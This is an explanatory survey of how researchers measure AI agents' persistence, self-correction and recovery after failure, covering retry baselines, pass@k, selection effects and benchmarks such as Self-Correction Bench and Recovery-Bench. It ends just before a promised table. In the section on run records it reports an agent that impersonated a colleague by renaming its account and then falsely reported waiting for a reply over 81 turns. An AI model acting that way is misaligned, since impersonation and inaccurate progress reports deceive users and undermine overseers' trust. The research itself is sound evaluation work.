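# Measuring self-correction and persistence in AI systems that fail repeatedly on hard, novel problems

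## What is being measured: persistence, self-correction and recovery

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, taking an action, seeing the result and choosing the next action. Agents write software, search the web and work on research problems. Most first attempts at a hard new problem fail, so the outcome depends largely on what the agent does next. It may quit, try the same thing again, or learn something and try a better approach. Researchers measure this behaviour with experiments and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Their results bear on a dispute over whether systems that handle failure badly can develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

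### How an agent works on a task

A language model on its own only reads and writes text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and memory, carries out the actions it writes, and sets the rules for when the work ends. Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so a poor result may come from either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that extra harness software does not consistently make agents more reliable.

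At each step, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model can see: the task, the instructions and a record of earlier steps. The model writes an action, such as a command that runs a program's tests. The harness executes the action, then adds the action and its result to the context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, notes that nearly every harness adds them word for word, so a failed action stays in the context next to its error message. Feedback is information from outside the model about how the attempt went, such as a test result or a score. A run is the whole sequence from the first action to the stopping point. Every run has a budget, which may limit the number of actions, the hours, or the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

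After a failure, the agent can stop, repeat what it did, or use the feedback to revise its approach. The harness can also wipe the context and start a new run with no memory of the old one, which is called an independent restart.

### Five behaviours in one example

Suppose a program adds up invoices, and one of its ten tests fails because a total comes out one cent too high. An agent has 40 actions to repair the program. It guesses that the tax rate is wrong, changes the rate and runs the tests again, and now four fail. The original error is still there, and the agent has added another.

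If the agent reports at action 6 that it cannot repair the program, with 34 actions left, that is *premature stopping*. If it keeps adjusting the tax rate after the tests have ruled that out as the cause, that is *perseveration*, a term from psychology for a response that continues after it has lost its purpose. If it traces the three new failures to its own edit and restores the old rate, that is *self-correction*. (Self-correction is *intrinsic* when the model finds the mistake without feedback, which here would mean rereading the code without running the tests.) One test still fails, and the agent shows *persistence* by making further, informed attempts. It prints the intermediate sums, sees that the program rounds every line before adding, and moves the rounding to the end. All ten tests pass at action 23, which is *recovery* because the run succeeded from a state that contained earlier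 errors.

An agent can show some of these behaviours without the others. It might restore the old tax rate and then quit, which is self-correction followed by premature stopping. It might test 30 sensible ideas and never find the fault. If the harness had wiped everything at action 6, a second run might have solved the task at once, but neither run would have shown recovery.

Counting these behaviours in real runs requires a stricter rule, and the result depends heavily on which rule is used. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted an agent as repeating itself when it called the same tool with identical inputs three or more times in a row. One anonymous model did so in 28.9% of its runs. In 55.3% of its runs, the wording of consecutive reasoning steps was more than 75% alike, so the exact-match rule missed much of the repetition. *Neurosymbolic Embodied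 Agents* (2026) reports a wider gap for a model acting in a simulated household. The model seldom repeated the exact request that had failed (4.6%) but often fell into loops of alternating views or repeated actions (58.0%).

Repetition can also be the right response. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), actions fail at random 15% of the time, so a call that timed out may well work on the next try. Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately after 71.8% of timeouts, while the small open model GPT-OSS 20B never did. A count of raw repeats would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) avoids this problem in its card-sorting test, where a hidden rule changes without notice. It counts a response as perseverative only when the model picks a rule that feedback has excluded since the last change.

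*Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) estimates how many failures involve premature stopping. A larger model sorted the failures of two small vision models on hard image-search problems into four types. Giving up and answering too early together made up 75.1% of failures for one model and 85.4% for the other. A human checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 96% of them. Both models are small, and the figures do not carry over to the strongest agents of late 2026.

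### Two senses of brittleness

Brittleness is a loss of performance after a small disturbance. Writers on AI use the word in two senses. Brittleness in training means that learning stalls or collapses, for example because every attempt at a task fails and the training method has no success to reinforce. Brittleness in behaviour means that one error by the trained agent, or one small change in its surroundings, ruins a run. Either kind can occur without the other.

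Agents can also handle one kind of disturbance well and another badly. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* tests 15 agents and scores their robustness from 0 to 1. Most handle technical faults in their tools almost perfectly (0.81 to 1.00). They handle reworded instructions less well (0.76 to 0.96), even though the task stays the same. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents several interchangeable groups of tools and changed which group worked, without warning, in the middle of a session. When the new working group was one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 39%. GPT-5.5 managed this mostly by calling several groups at once, without settling on the right tool.

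### The claim about general intelligence

Some people argue that brittleness of training and behaviour is a barrier to AGI. The argument joins three statements:

- General intelligence requires persistence, self-correction and recovery.
- Current systems lack these abilities.
- Training cannot easily supply them.

The barrier exists only if all of these claims are true, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. A benchmark on which agents quit early supports the claim about current systems, but it doesn't show whether next year's training will stop them from quitting early. An agent that solved every problem through thousands of blind restarts would cast doubt on whether the abilities are needed, however badly it handled each failure.

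### The baseline: trying again without learning

An agent that restarts from scratch after each failure can often succeed without learning anything from its failures. If it has a chance p of solving a task in one attempt, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65%. An agent must succeed more often than this in the same number of attempts to support a claim that it benefits from its failures.

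The same reasoning covers agents that do remember. Let p₁ be the chance of success on the first attempt, p₂ the chance on the second given that the first has failed, and so on. The chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k).

Restarts keep every term at p. An agent that only repeats one failed idea has p₂ = p₃ = 0 (unless the failure was bad luck), and stays at 10% however many attempts it makes. An agent that learns has rising terms. With chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it succeeds within three attempts 50% of the time, against 27% for three restarts. Learning helps most when p is tiny, because a 50% chance of success takes about 0.7/p restarts, which is seven when p = 0.1 and roughly 700 when p = 0.001. The baseline also assumes that something, such as a set of tests or a proof checker, can recognise a success.

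Leaving this baseline out can reverse a conclusion. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave a small code model 378 short programming tasks. It solved 56.6% on the first attempt, 68.8% with up to eight retries in which it saw its failed program and the test output, and 74.9% with eight blind retries. Without the blind retries, feedback would have appeared to add 12 points. The result depends on the model, though. Verma's largest model, with seven billion parameters, did about equally well with or without feedback, and *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that for three stronger models, repairing a failed program worked at least as well as starting afresh and used fewer tokens.

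### pass@k and pass^k

Benchmarks report repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts. Pass^k ("pass hat k"), which *τ-bench* (2024) proposed for work such as customer service, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For a single task with success chance p, pass^k equals p^k: an agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets through three attempts without a failure only 42% of the time. To estimate the two from n recorded attempts with c successes, researchers take every possible group of k attempts and count the share with at least one success, or with nothing but successes. In symbols, with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a,

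pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k).

The two figures can differ widely. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, solved 51.7% of tasks on an average attempt, 89.4% at least once in 20 attempts, and only 10.9% every time. The low figure matters to a customer, but an open problem in mathematics needs only one success, so pass@k is the natural measure there. Neither figure measures learning from failure, because the attempts share no memory.

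### The selection effect

Claude Opus 5 led the same benchmark with 66.5% on an average attempt and 47.5% on pass^20. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been 0.665^20, or about 0.03%. The tasks evidently vary widely in difficulty, and the model rarely fails a large share of them.

This variation can mislead anyone who studies second attempts. For example, an agent might face 1,600 tasks, half of them impossible and half with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. Its attempts are independent, and it drops each task once it has solved it.

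| Attempt | Tasks left | Of these, solvable | Solved now | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 25% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 400 | 200 | 17% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 10% |
| 4 | 900 | 100 | 50 | 6% |

The success rate falls from 25% to 6% because the agent's successes remove solvable tasks from the pool, while the impossible ones stay. The agent itself has not changed, though an observer might conclude that failure discourages or confuses it. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes this effect in human populations. Released convicts reoffend less as the years pass, but this need not mean that any individual reforms. People at constant high risk may soon return to prison, leaving behind those whose risk was always low.

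For the same reason, the restart formula overestimates success when p is an average over many tasks. In the table the average is 25%, for which the formula predicts 68% success within four attempts; the true figure is 47%. Real agents show gaps of this kind. USEagent, a software-engineering agent, solved 33.2% of its tasks at the first attempt, and Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, calculated that five fresh attempts should then solve 87%. They solved 49.5%, and Yang attributes the shortfall to differences in difficulty between tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied 128 mathematics problems. They found that the chance of continued failure on each problem shrank exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average over all problems improved much more slowly because a few problems had very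 small chances of success.

Selection can also make an agent look better than it is. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it falls as runs grow longer, the agent may be recovering from its errors, or runs on the harder tasks may have failed early, leaving only the easier ones. The safest comparison is therefore between an agent that remembers its failures and restarts of the same agent on the same tasks.

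### What a sound measurement needs

That comparison is fair only when both methods have the same computing budget, which an equal number of attempts does not guarantee. In Verma's experiment, retries with written reflection on each failure used 345,000 tokens, while blind retries used 63,000. Stopping early also distorts the comparison, because a restart lets the agent use budget it had left unspent. According to *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), this accounts for most of the gain from restarts on long tasks. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), an early study that held the budget equal, found that repair did not always beat fresh attempts, especially when the budget was small. More recently, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models generally gain less from splitting their computing budget over several runs.

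A final score cannot show which of the five behaviours took place, so researchers also need a record of the whole run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The score counts this the same as any other failure. Wang and colleagues used an AI annotator to review 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, evidence against the central error had appeared before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A separate text search found runs that are poor evidence of the agent's judgement. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter had shut down the lead agent, and the harness had then issued a final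 answer that no agent had written.

The tasks must also be new to the model, or it may succeed by remembering or looking up the answers. Princeton researchers found many cases in which agents working on GAIA, a public set of questions that often require web browsing, went straight to websites that hosted the answers. But new tasks may be faulty or impossible. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is usually broken, and recommends writing a reference solution to prove that the task can be solved. A problem that nobody has solved has no reference solution, so a long series of failures may reflect either a weak agent or an impossible task.

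## Correcting a wrong answer without outside help

In the simplest test of intrinsic self-correction, a model answers a question, someone asks it to check its work, and it answers again. The model gets no information about whether its first answer was right, so it has to judge that for itself. It can therefore correct a wrong answer or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Let a be the share of questions that a model answers correctly at first, f the share of its wrong answers that a review fixes, and s the share of its right answers that the review spoils. Accuracy after the review is

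a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f.

Self-correction improves accuracy only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, f is the share of its wrong answers that it fixes, and s is the share of its right answers that it makes wrong. A model that starts at 50% accuracy improves whenever f is greater than s, but one that starts at 95% improves only if f is more than 19 times s.

### Early results

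Several groups reported in 2023 that models improved a great deal when asked to criticise and revise their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of these experiments. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to revise it, up to twice. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one revision and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 problems, but GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy.

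The earlier gains had other explanations. Some researchers had used the answer key to stop the reviewing as soon as the model was right, which sets s to zero, so any corrected answer raises the score. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the same everyday questions. Other studies had compared a single answer with a method that used many responses. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems, they used nine responses per problem and reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. In a writing task, some instructions had appeared only in the request to revise. When Huang and colleagues put them in the first request, revision lowered the score from 81.8% to 75.1%.

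### Training a model to revise

A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained self-correction directly with a method called SCoRe. They first tried training a model on examples of successful corrections. The model learned to leave its answers almost unchanged, or to fix the errors in the examples but not the ones it now made itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, did no better, because a model can get the full reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer, without learning to revise.

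SCoRe removes this shortcut in two stages. The first stage rewards correct second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the untrained model, so the model can increase its reward only by changing its answer. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second, α(r₂ − r₁), where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Fixing an error adds α to the reward, spoiling a correct answer subtracts α, and repeating an answer adds nothing.

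The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems. Before training, reviewing its own answers lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, reviewing raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. The effect of reviewing improved by 15.6 points, but 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model had mainly learned when to leave its answers unchanged, and the share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On programming problems, by contrast, the effect of reviewing improved by 9.2 points for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and 7.3 of those points came from correcting more wrong answers.

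SCoRe also gained more from revision than from fresh attempts when both methods generated 32 solutions per mathematics problem. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions scored 7.4 points higher than a single solution, while generating 16 and revising each once scored 10.5 points higher. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so the result doesn't extend to longer chains of revisions.

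Developers now train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and often revise it partway through without being asked. A test of self-correction therefore also has to look at how a model revises its work within a single response.

### Self-Correction Bench: one error, two authors

A model that doesn't correct an error may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or may fail to use that knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these two cases by planting errors. In one condition, Tsui wrote a wrong answer into the model's own reply, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and let the model continue. In the other, Tsui put the same question and wrong answer in the user's message. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply evidently has the knowledge it needs.

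The benchmark has three sets of errors. The first contains 286 trivial questions with answers that are off by one or reversed. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each of 1,313 worked GSM8K solutions. The third contains 448 solutions in which language models had made genuine mistakes. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

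The blind spot is 0 when a model corrects its own errors as often as the user's, and 1 when it corrects only the user's. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors when they came from a user and 42.7% when they were in its own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot over the three sets was 64.5%. Individual models varied widely, and Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 97% on the inserted mistakes.

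Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. The table gives the average share of errors that the 14 models corrected.

| Error set | In own reply | In own reply, then "Wait" | In user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Mistakes inserted into word problems | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Genuine model mistakes | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

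"But" and "However" also worked, though less well. Every reply in the benchmark contains an error, so the experiment does not measure s. A model that reconsidered everything after "Wait" would score well on the benchmark but might change many right answers to wrong ones in ordinary use.

The comparison also varies where the error appears. An error in the user's message comes before a new reply, while an error in the model's own reply often comes at a natural place to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of authorship from that of position. Some of the blind spot may be a tendency to stop after giving an answer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a new session, where the work arrives as outside input, but does not measure whether this removes the blind spot.

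Tests with planted errors also overstate what a model could catch in practice. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's errors. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the source of the problems. The test does not show whether the models missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to use it even when the errors appeared to be a user's.

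### Why reasoning models revise more

Reasoning models had almost no blind spot in the same test, and in some cases a slightly negative one. Tsui attributes this to their training data. Ordinary training examples are polished answers written or preferred by people, who rarely leave in a mistake followed by its correction. In several popular collections of such examples, the median number of words like "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" is zero. In two collections of text generated by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170.

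Reinforcement learning produces such text because the reward depends on the final answer. A model that makes a mistake and recovers gets the same reward as if it had made none, but it gets no reward if it fails to recover. Training therefore makes the model more likely to use whatever wording tends to come before a successful recovery.

A small experiment supports the explanation. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had probably acquired a general habit rather than new knowledge. A comparison within one model, Qwen3-32B, also supports it. With reasoning off, the model corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning reasoning on raised it to 89.4%.

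More revision does not always correct more errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first candidate answer. Most of this reflection confirmed the answer. Usually less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. This is compatible with Tsui's results because the count excludes corrections made before the first candidate answer and covers the models' own errors, which are harder for them to detect than planted ones. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, longer reasoning during self-correction was associated with lower accuracy.

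Few measurements cover the strongest current models. Tsui's method requires writing the beginning of the model's reply, which is not possible with most closed models. The newest closed model in Tsui's results is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) includes reasoning models in its tests of extra revision, but its design does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and argues that the benefit depends on the task.

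### CorrectBench: comparing methods of revision

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared 11 self-correction methods on the seven sets of questions in the CorrectBench benchmark and sorted the methods into three groups. S1 methods are intrinsic, meaning the model revises its answer without outside help. In chain-of-verification, for example, the model writes questions that would check its answer, answers them separately and then revises. S2 methods use outside help such as web search. S3 methods train the model to correct itself.

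Averaged over nine models, the better S1 methods raised accuracy. Self-Refine, in which the model alternates between criticism and revision, raised it by 6.7 points on competition mathematics and 5.3 on GSM8K. Another S1 method, Reflexion without its usual tools, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 18.8 points. The largest gains came on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where Self-Refine raised the average from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The lower starting score suggests that many first answers failed for reasons other than difficulty, such as their format, and that revision fixed some of them.

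Models can also achieve some of the remaining gains without revising their answers. Telling them to think step by step in their first answer brought GSM8K accuracy to 92.0%, level with Self-Refine (91.7%) and chain-of-verification (92.2%). The same instruction lowered accuracy on competition mathematics, so the revision methods did contribute something there. The benchmark does not compare these methods with a majority vote that uses the same amount of compute, which debate failed to beat in 2023.

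On three of the harder sets, Tie and colleagues found that chain-of-verification corrected 40.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. By the formula above, the method raises accuracy at those rates if the model starts below 84%. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, the rates were 52.1% and 6.7%, which puts the break-even point at 89%. The model started just below that, at 88.3%, and finished at 88.5%.

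Tie and colleagues attribute the small gains of reasoning models to their high starting scores, which leave little room for improvement. They give detailed results for two models that they classify as reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 gained 5.9 points from chain-of-verification on one set of algebra questions, lost 12.3 on competition mathematics and stayed within a point of its starting score on three other sets. QwQ-32B gained 30 points on GSM8K, but its first score was only 63%, well below that of much smaller models, so its gain too may have come from fixing badly formatted answers. The S3 results are even harder to interpret because they compare four different trained models with one common baseline, which mixes the effect of training with differences between the models.

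CorrectBench's conclusion also mentions diminishing returns in longer chains of correction, but its result tables give only final scores. Huang and colleagues report scores for each round, and the trend differs by model. GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell with each round, while GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 91.5% to 88.0% and then rose to 90.0%.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

A model may fail to correct a wrong answer because it doesn't notice that anything is wrong, looks for the error in the wrong place, or finds the error but can't fix it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested detecting, locating, and fixing errors separately. Each model attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, and Li used only the wrong solutions.

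| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Judged wrong by the model | Fixed in one review | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 60.8% |

The two weaker models fixed 1.6 and 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as the strongest model did. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors.

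The difference may be due to chance, since DeepSeek's figure is based on 5 repairs out of 30. Three more repairs would have matched GPT-3.5's rate, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate, 6% to 35%, includes both of the other rates.

Even a real difference would not show that stronger models are worse at correction, because of the selection effect. DeepSeek had already solved most of the problems that the other models struggled with, so its remaining errors come from harder ones. Suppose two models each fix 30% of their errors on easier problems and 15% on harder ones. If the weaker model fails on 138 easier and 30 harder problems, it fixes 27% of its errors. If the stronger one fails only on the 30 harder problems, it fixes 15%, so the "paradox" appears even though the two models are equally good at correction.

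A fair comparison gives both models the same errors, as Self-Correction Bench does. Llama 3.3 70B corrected 27.5% of the mistakes inserted into its own GSM8K solutions, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B corrected 1.9%. On mistakes that models had actually made, they corrected 24.6% and 2.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 also did better than the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku on both sets, though it did worse on the trivial questions. Overall, the stronger models corrected more errors, which is the opposite of Li's finding.

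GPT-3.5 judged 81.5% of its wrong solutions to be wrong, but Li did not ask it to judge its right solutions, and a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Claude 3 Haiku fixed more errors than it recognised, presumably by solving the problem again and getting a different answer. Repeated solving could also explain the results over three rounds. If each round were an independent attempt at the one-round success rate, GPT-3.5 would fix 61% of its errors and Claude 64%, close to what Li observed. The same calculation gives 42% for DeepSeek, which reached only 20%, as one would expect if most of its errors come from problems it cannot solve.

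To test error location, Li had each model name the faulty step and then attempt a repair using that hint. The repair rate fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude, but rose to 26.7% for DeepSeek. A model that names the wrong step misdirects its own repair, so these rates reflect the quality of the hints as much as the models' skill at repair.

### From school problems to hard ones

On hard problems, where a is close to zero, a model has almost no right answers to spoil, so the main danger in the early results nearly disappears. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, reviews already did less damage on harder questions. In 69.6% of the cases where a review spoiled a right answer, the model had found a problem that did not exist. On hard problems, it is more relevant to compare f with the success rate of a fresh attempt.

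The knowledge needed to check an answer limits f. *MatSciBench* notes that checking a solution in materials science often takes nearly the same knowledge as solving the problem. A few thousand training examples can teach a model to say "Wait", and this habit can bring out knowledge the model already has. Neither the training nor the habit helps with an error that the model cannot recognise. These tests also don't measure persistence, because they allow one to three rounds, provide no way to run an experiment, and use questions with known answers.

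Tsui's data on real errors include a direct comparison of easier and harder problems. Three models, each with only seven or eight billion parameters, were shown their own uncorrected mathematical errors as if a user had made them. The published rates imply that they caught 32 of 274 errors (12%) on school and standard competition problems, and 18 of 370 (5%) on olympiad-level problems. Because the models are so small, the difference between the rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

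## Continuing from a failed attempt

An agent that fails on a real task leaves behind not only a wrong answer but also edited files, installed software and a context full of actions that did not work. If the next attempt starts from this state, the agent has to solve the task and also decide what to keep.

### Recovery-Bench

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a benchmark that starts agents in the middle of another agent's failure. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, took its tasks from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works by typing commands into a computer terminal. A weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempted the tasks from a clean start. Letta kept only the failed runs and had five stronger models continue from the state that gpt-4o-mini had left. It varied how much the new agent could see:

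- the changed environment alone, such as edited files
- the environment and a summary of the earlier actions
- the environment and the full list of earlier actions

The five models solved an average of 26.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks from a clean start and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench. The changed environment alone lowered scores considerably, adding the summary lowered them further, and scores were lowest with the full list of actions. Letta uses the term *context pollution* for the leftovers of a failure, such as wrong actions or misleading reasoning, that stay in an agent's working context.

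The comparison with a clean start is flawed because Recovery-Bench leaves out the tasks that gpt-4o-mini solved. Those were presumably among the easiest, so scores would have fallen somewhat without any pollution. But even if the stronger models could solve all of them, leaving them out would explain the whole fall only if gpt-4o-mini had solved about 17% of Terminal-Bench, nearly as much as GPT-5 (20.2%). It also doesn't explain why agents did worse when they saw more of the history.

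The models' ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet led from a clean start with 34.8% but came third in recovery, while GPT-5 rose to first. o4-mini, which had the lowest clean score, overtook GPT-4.1. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving a task from a clean start, but did not test why GPT-5 was better at it. Reasoning training may have helped, since GPT-5 and o4-mini are reasoning models and GPT-4.1 is not. The conference abstract for *Recovery-Bench* describes GPT-5 as underperforming in the clean setting, so part of its rise may also reflect an unusually low starting score.

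These scores are now out of date. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 74.6% of a later version of the tasks from a clean start, according to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Letta's own leaderboard, last updated in February 2026, ranks models on *Context-Bench* and has no recovery scores.

### Inheriting work that looks finished

*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests more recent models in a similar position and avoids the selection problem by comparing both starting points on the same tasks. It uses 198 states left behind by three open models, all from attempts that the earlier agent had submitted as complete but that still failed hidden tests. The new agent received the original request and the inherited files, with no history and no hint that anything was wrong.

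When the five models continued from a failed attempt instead of starting afresh, their success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. The models' ranking on DeepSWE reversed. Most of the inherited work was nearly right, and the median inherited state on DeepSWE already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Yet in 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed DeepSWE runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The models passed most of those tests when they started afresh. In one case, an agent reviewed the inherited changes, ran the visible tests and submitted the work without altering a file.

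Li, Liu and colleagues use the term *acceptance bias* for this behavior, in which the agent works out what remains to be done from the existing work without checking that work against the request. This is more a failure to detect a problem than to recover from one. When an agent's own tests have just failed, it at least has evidence that something is wrong.

Taking over a run partway through can itself lower the success rate. *ContinuityBench* interrupted runs at chosen points, whether or not anything had failed, and had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash resume them. Average success fell from 41.7% to 28.0%. Some of the loss in Recovery-Bench may therefore come from the handover rather than the errors in the history.

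### How one failure leads to another

A language model learns to continue text in keeping with what came before. When a harness adds a failed action and its error message to the context, the model may therefore copy the action, even though the error message is a reason to avoid it.

Gumaan measured which influence is stronger in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than those in leading agents. The main experiment used a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan chose a call that would fail, for example because it lacked a required argument, and calculated how likely each model was to write it before and after seeing it fail. The *corrective gain* is

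G = log P(call | context before the failure) − log P(call | context with the failed call and its error).

G is positive if the record of failure makes a repeat less likely. It was negative for all six models, so the record made a repeat more likely. The record raised the odds of each token in the failed call by a factor of about 2.8. Among four candidate calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

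Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, "Call recorded." The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Error messages had little influence either way, though in a second experiment with faulty programs they pushed the models slightly away from the failed program. The models could apparently make some use of the errors, but their tendency to copy was stronger.

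With greedy decoding, in which a model always writes the most probable next token, the models reproduced the exact failed call in an average of 19% of cases, up from none before the failure. The three SmolLM2 models did so in 27% to 43% of cases, and the other three in 0% to 3%.

In a further test, one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, worked freely on 24 tasks with up to six steps each. Here the repeat rate is the share of failed actions that repeat an earlier failed action from the same run character for character.

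| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error message | 42% | 31% |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Deleted the call and the error | 33% | 80% |
| Kept both, but blocked the model from writing the same call | 42% | 8% |

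The instruction made no clear difference to repetition. The fall from 31% to 24% could easily be due to chance, and the instruction had almost no effect in the probability measurements. Gumaan also reports four more solved tasks with the instruction, but does not claim to know the cause.

Deleting the failure led to by far the most repetition. It restored the context that had produced the bad call, and under greedy decoding the same context always produces the same call. Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure, and that the change must be something other than the failed action. This applies less to models that choose their words with some randomness, because a fresh attempt can differ without any new information. The blind retries in Verma's programming experiment depended on this variation.

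Preventing repetition did not help the model solve more tasks, either. In one run, the model wrote the same faulty call five times. When the harness blocked the call, the model wrote it again with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. Its repeat rate was zero by the strict measure, even though it had learned nothing about the fault.

Errors in the history can also make different errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues had models carry out long series of simple steps. When the researchers placed errors in the record of earlier steps, the models made more errors in later ones, an effect the paper calls *self-conditioning*. Larger models also showed the effect, but reasoning models did not. Gumaan found that larger models within each family copied less, but tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters. Neither result shows how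 strongly the best agents of late 2026 respond to their own failures.

### Telling a random fault from a real one

*ScrambleToolBench*, the benchmark in which some calls time out at random, also includes lasting faults, so it tests whether agents can tell the two apart. An agent gets 28 tools with meaningless names, such as fn_x9, and must work out what they do while solving five tasks in a row. In one condition, the random timeouts are the only faults. In another, a quarter of the tools swap names between tasks, so a call that used to work now does something else and the agent should stop relying on it.

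The benchmark records how often an agent repeats a call immediately after a timeout and how often at any later point. The table shows four of the 15 models in the condition with random timeouts.

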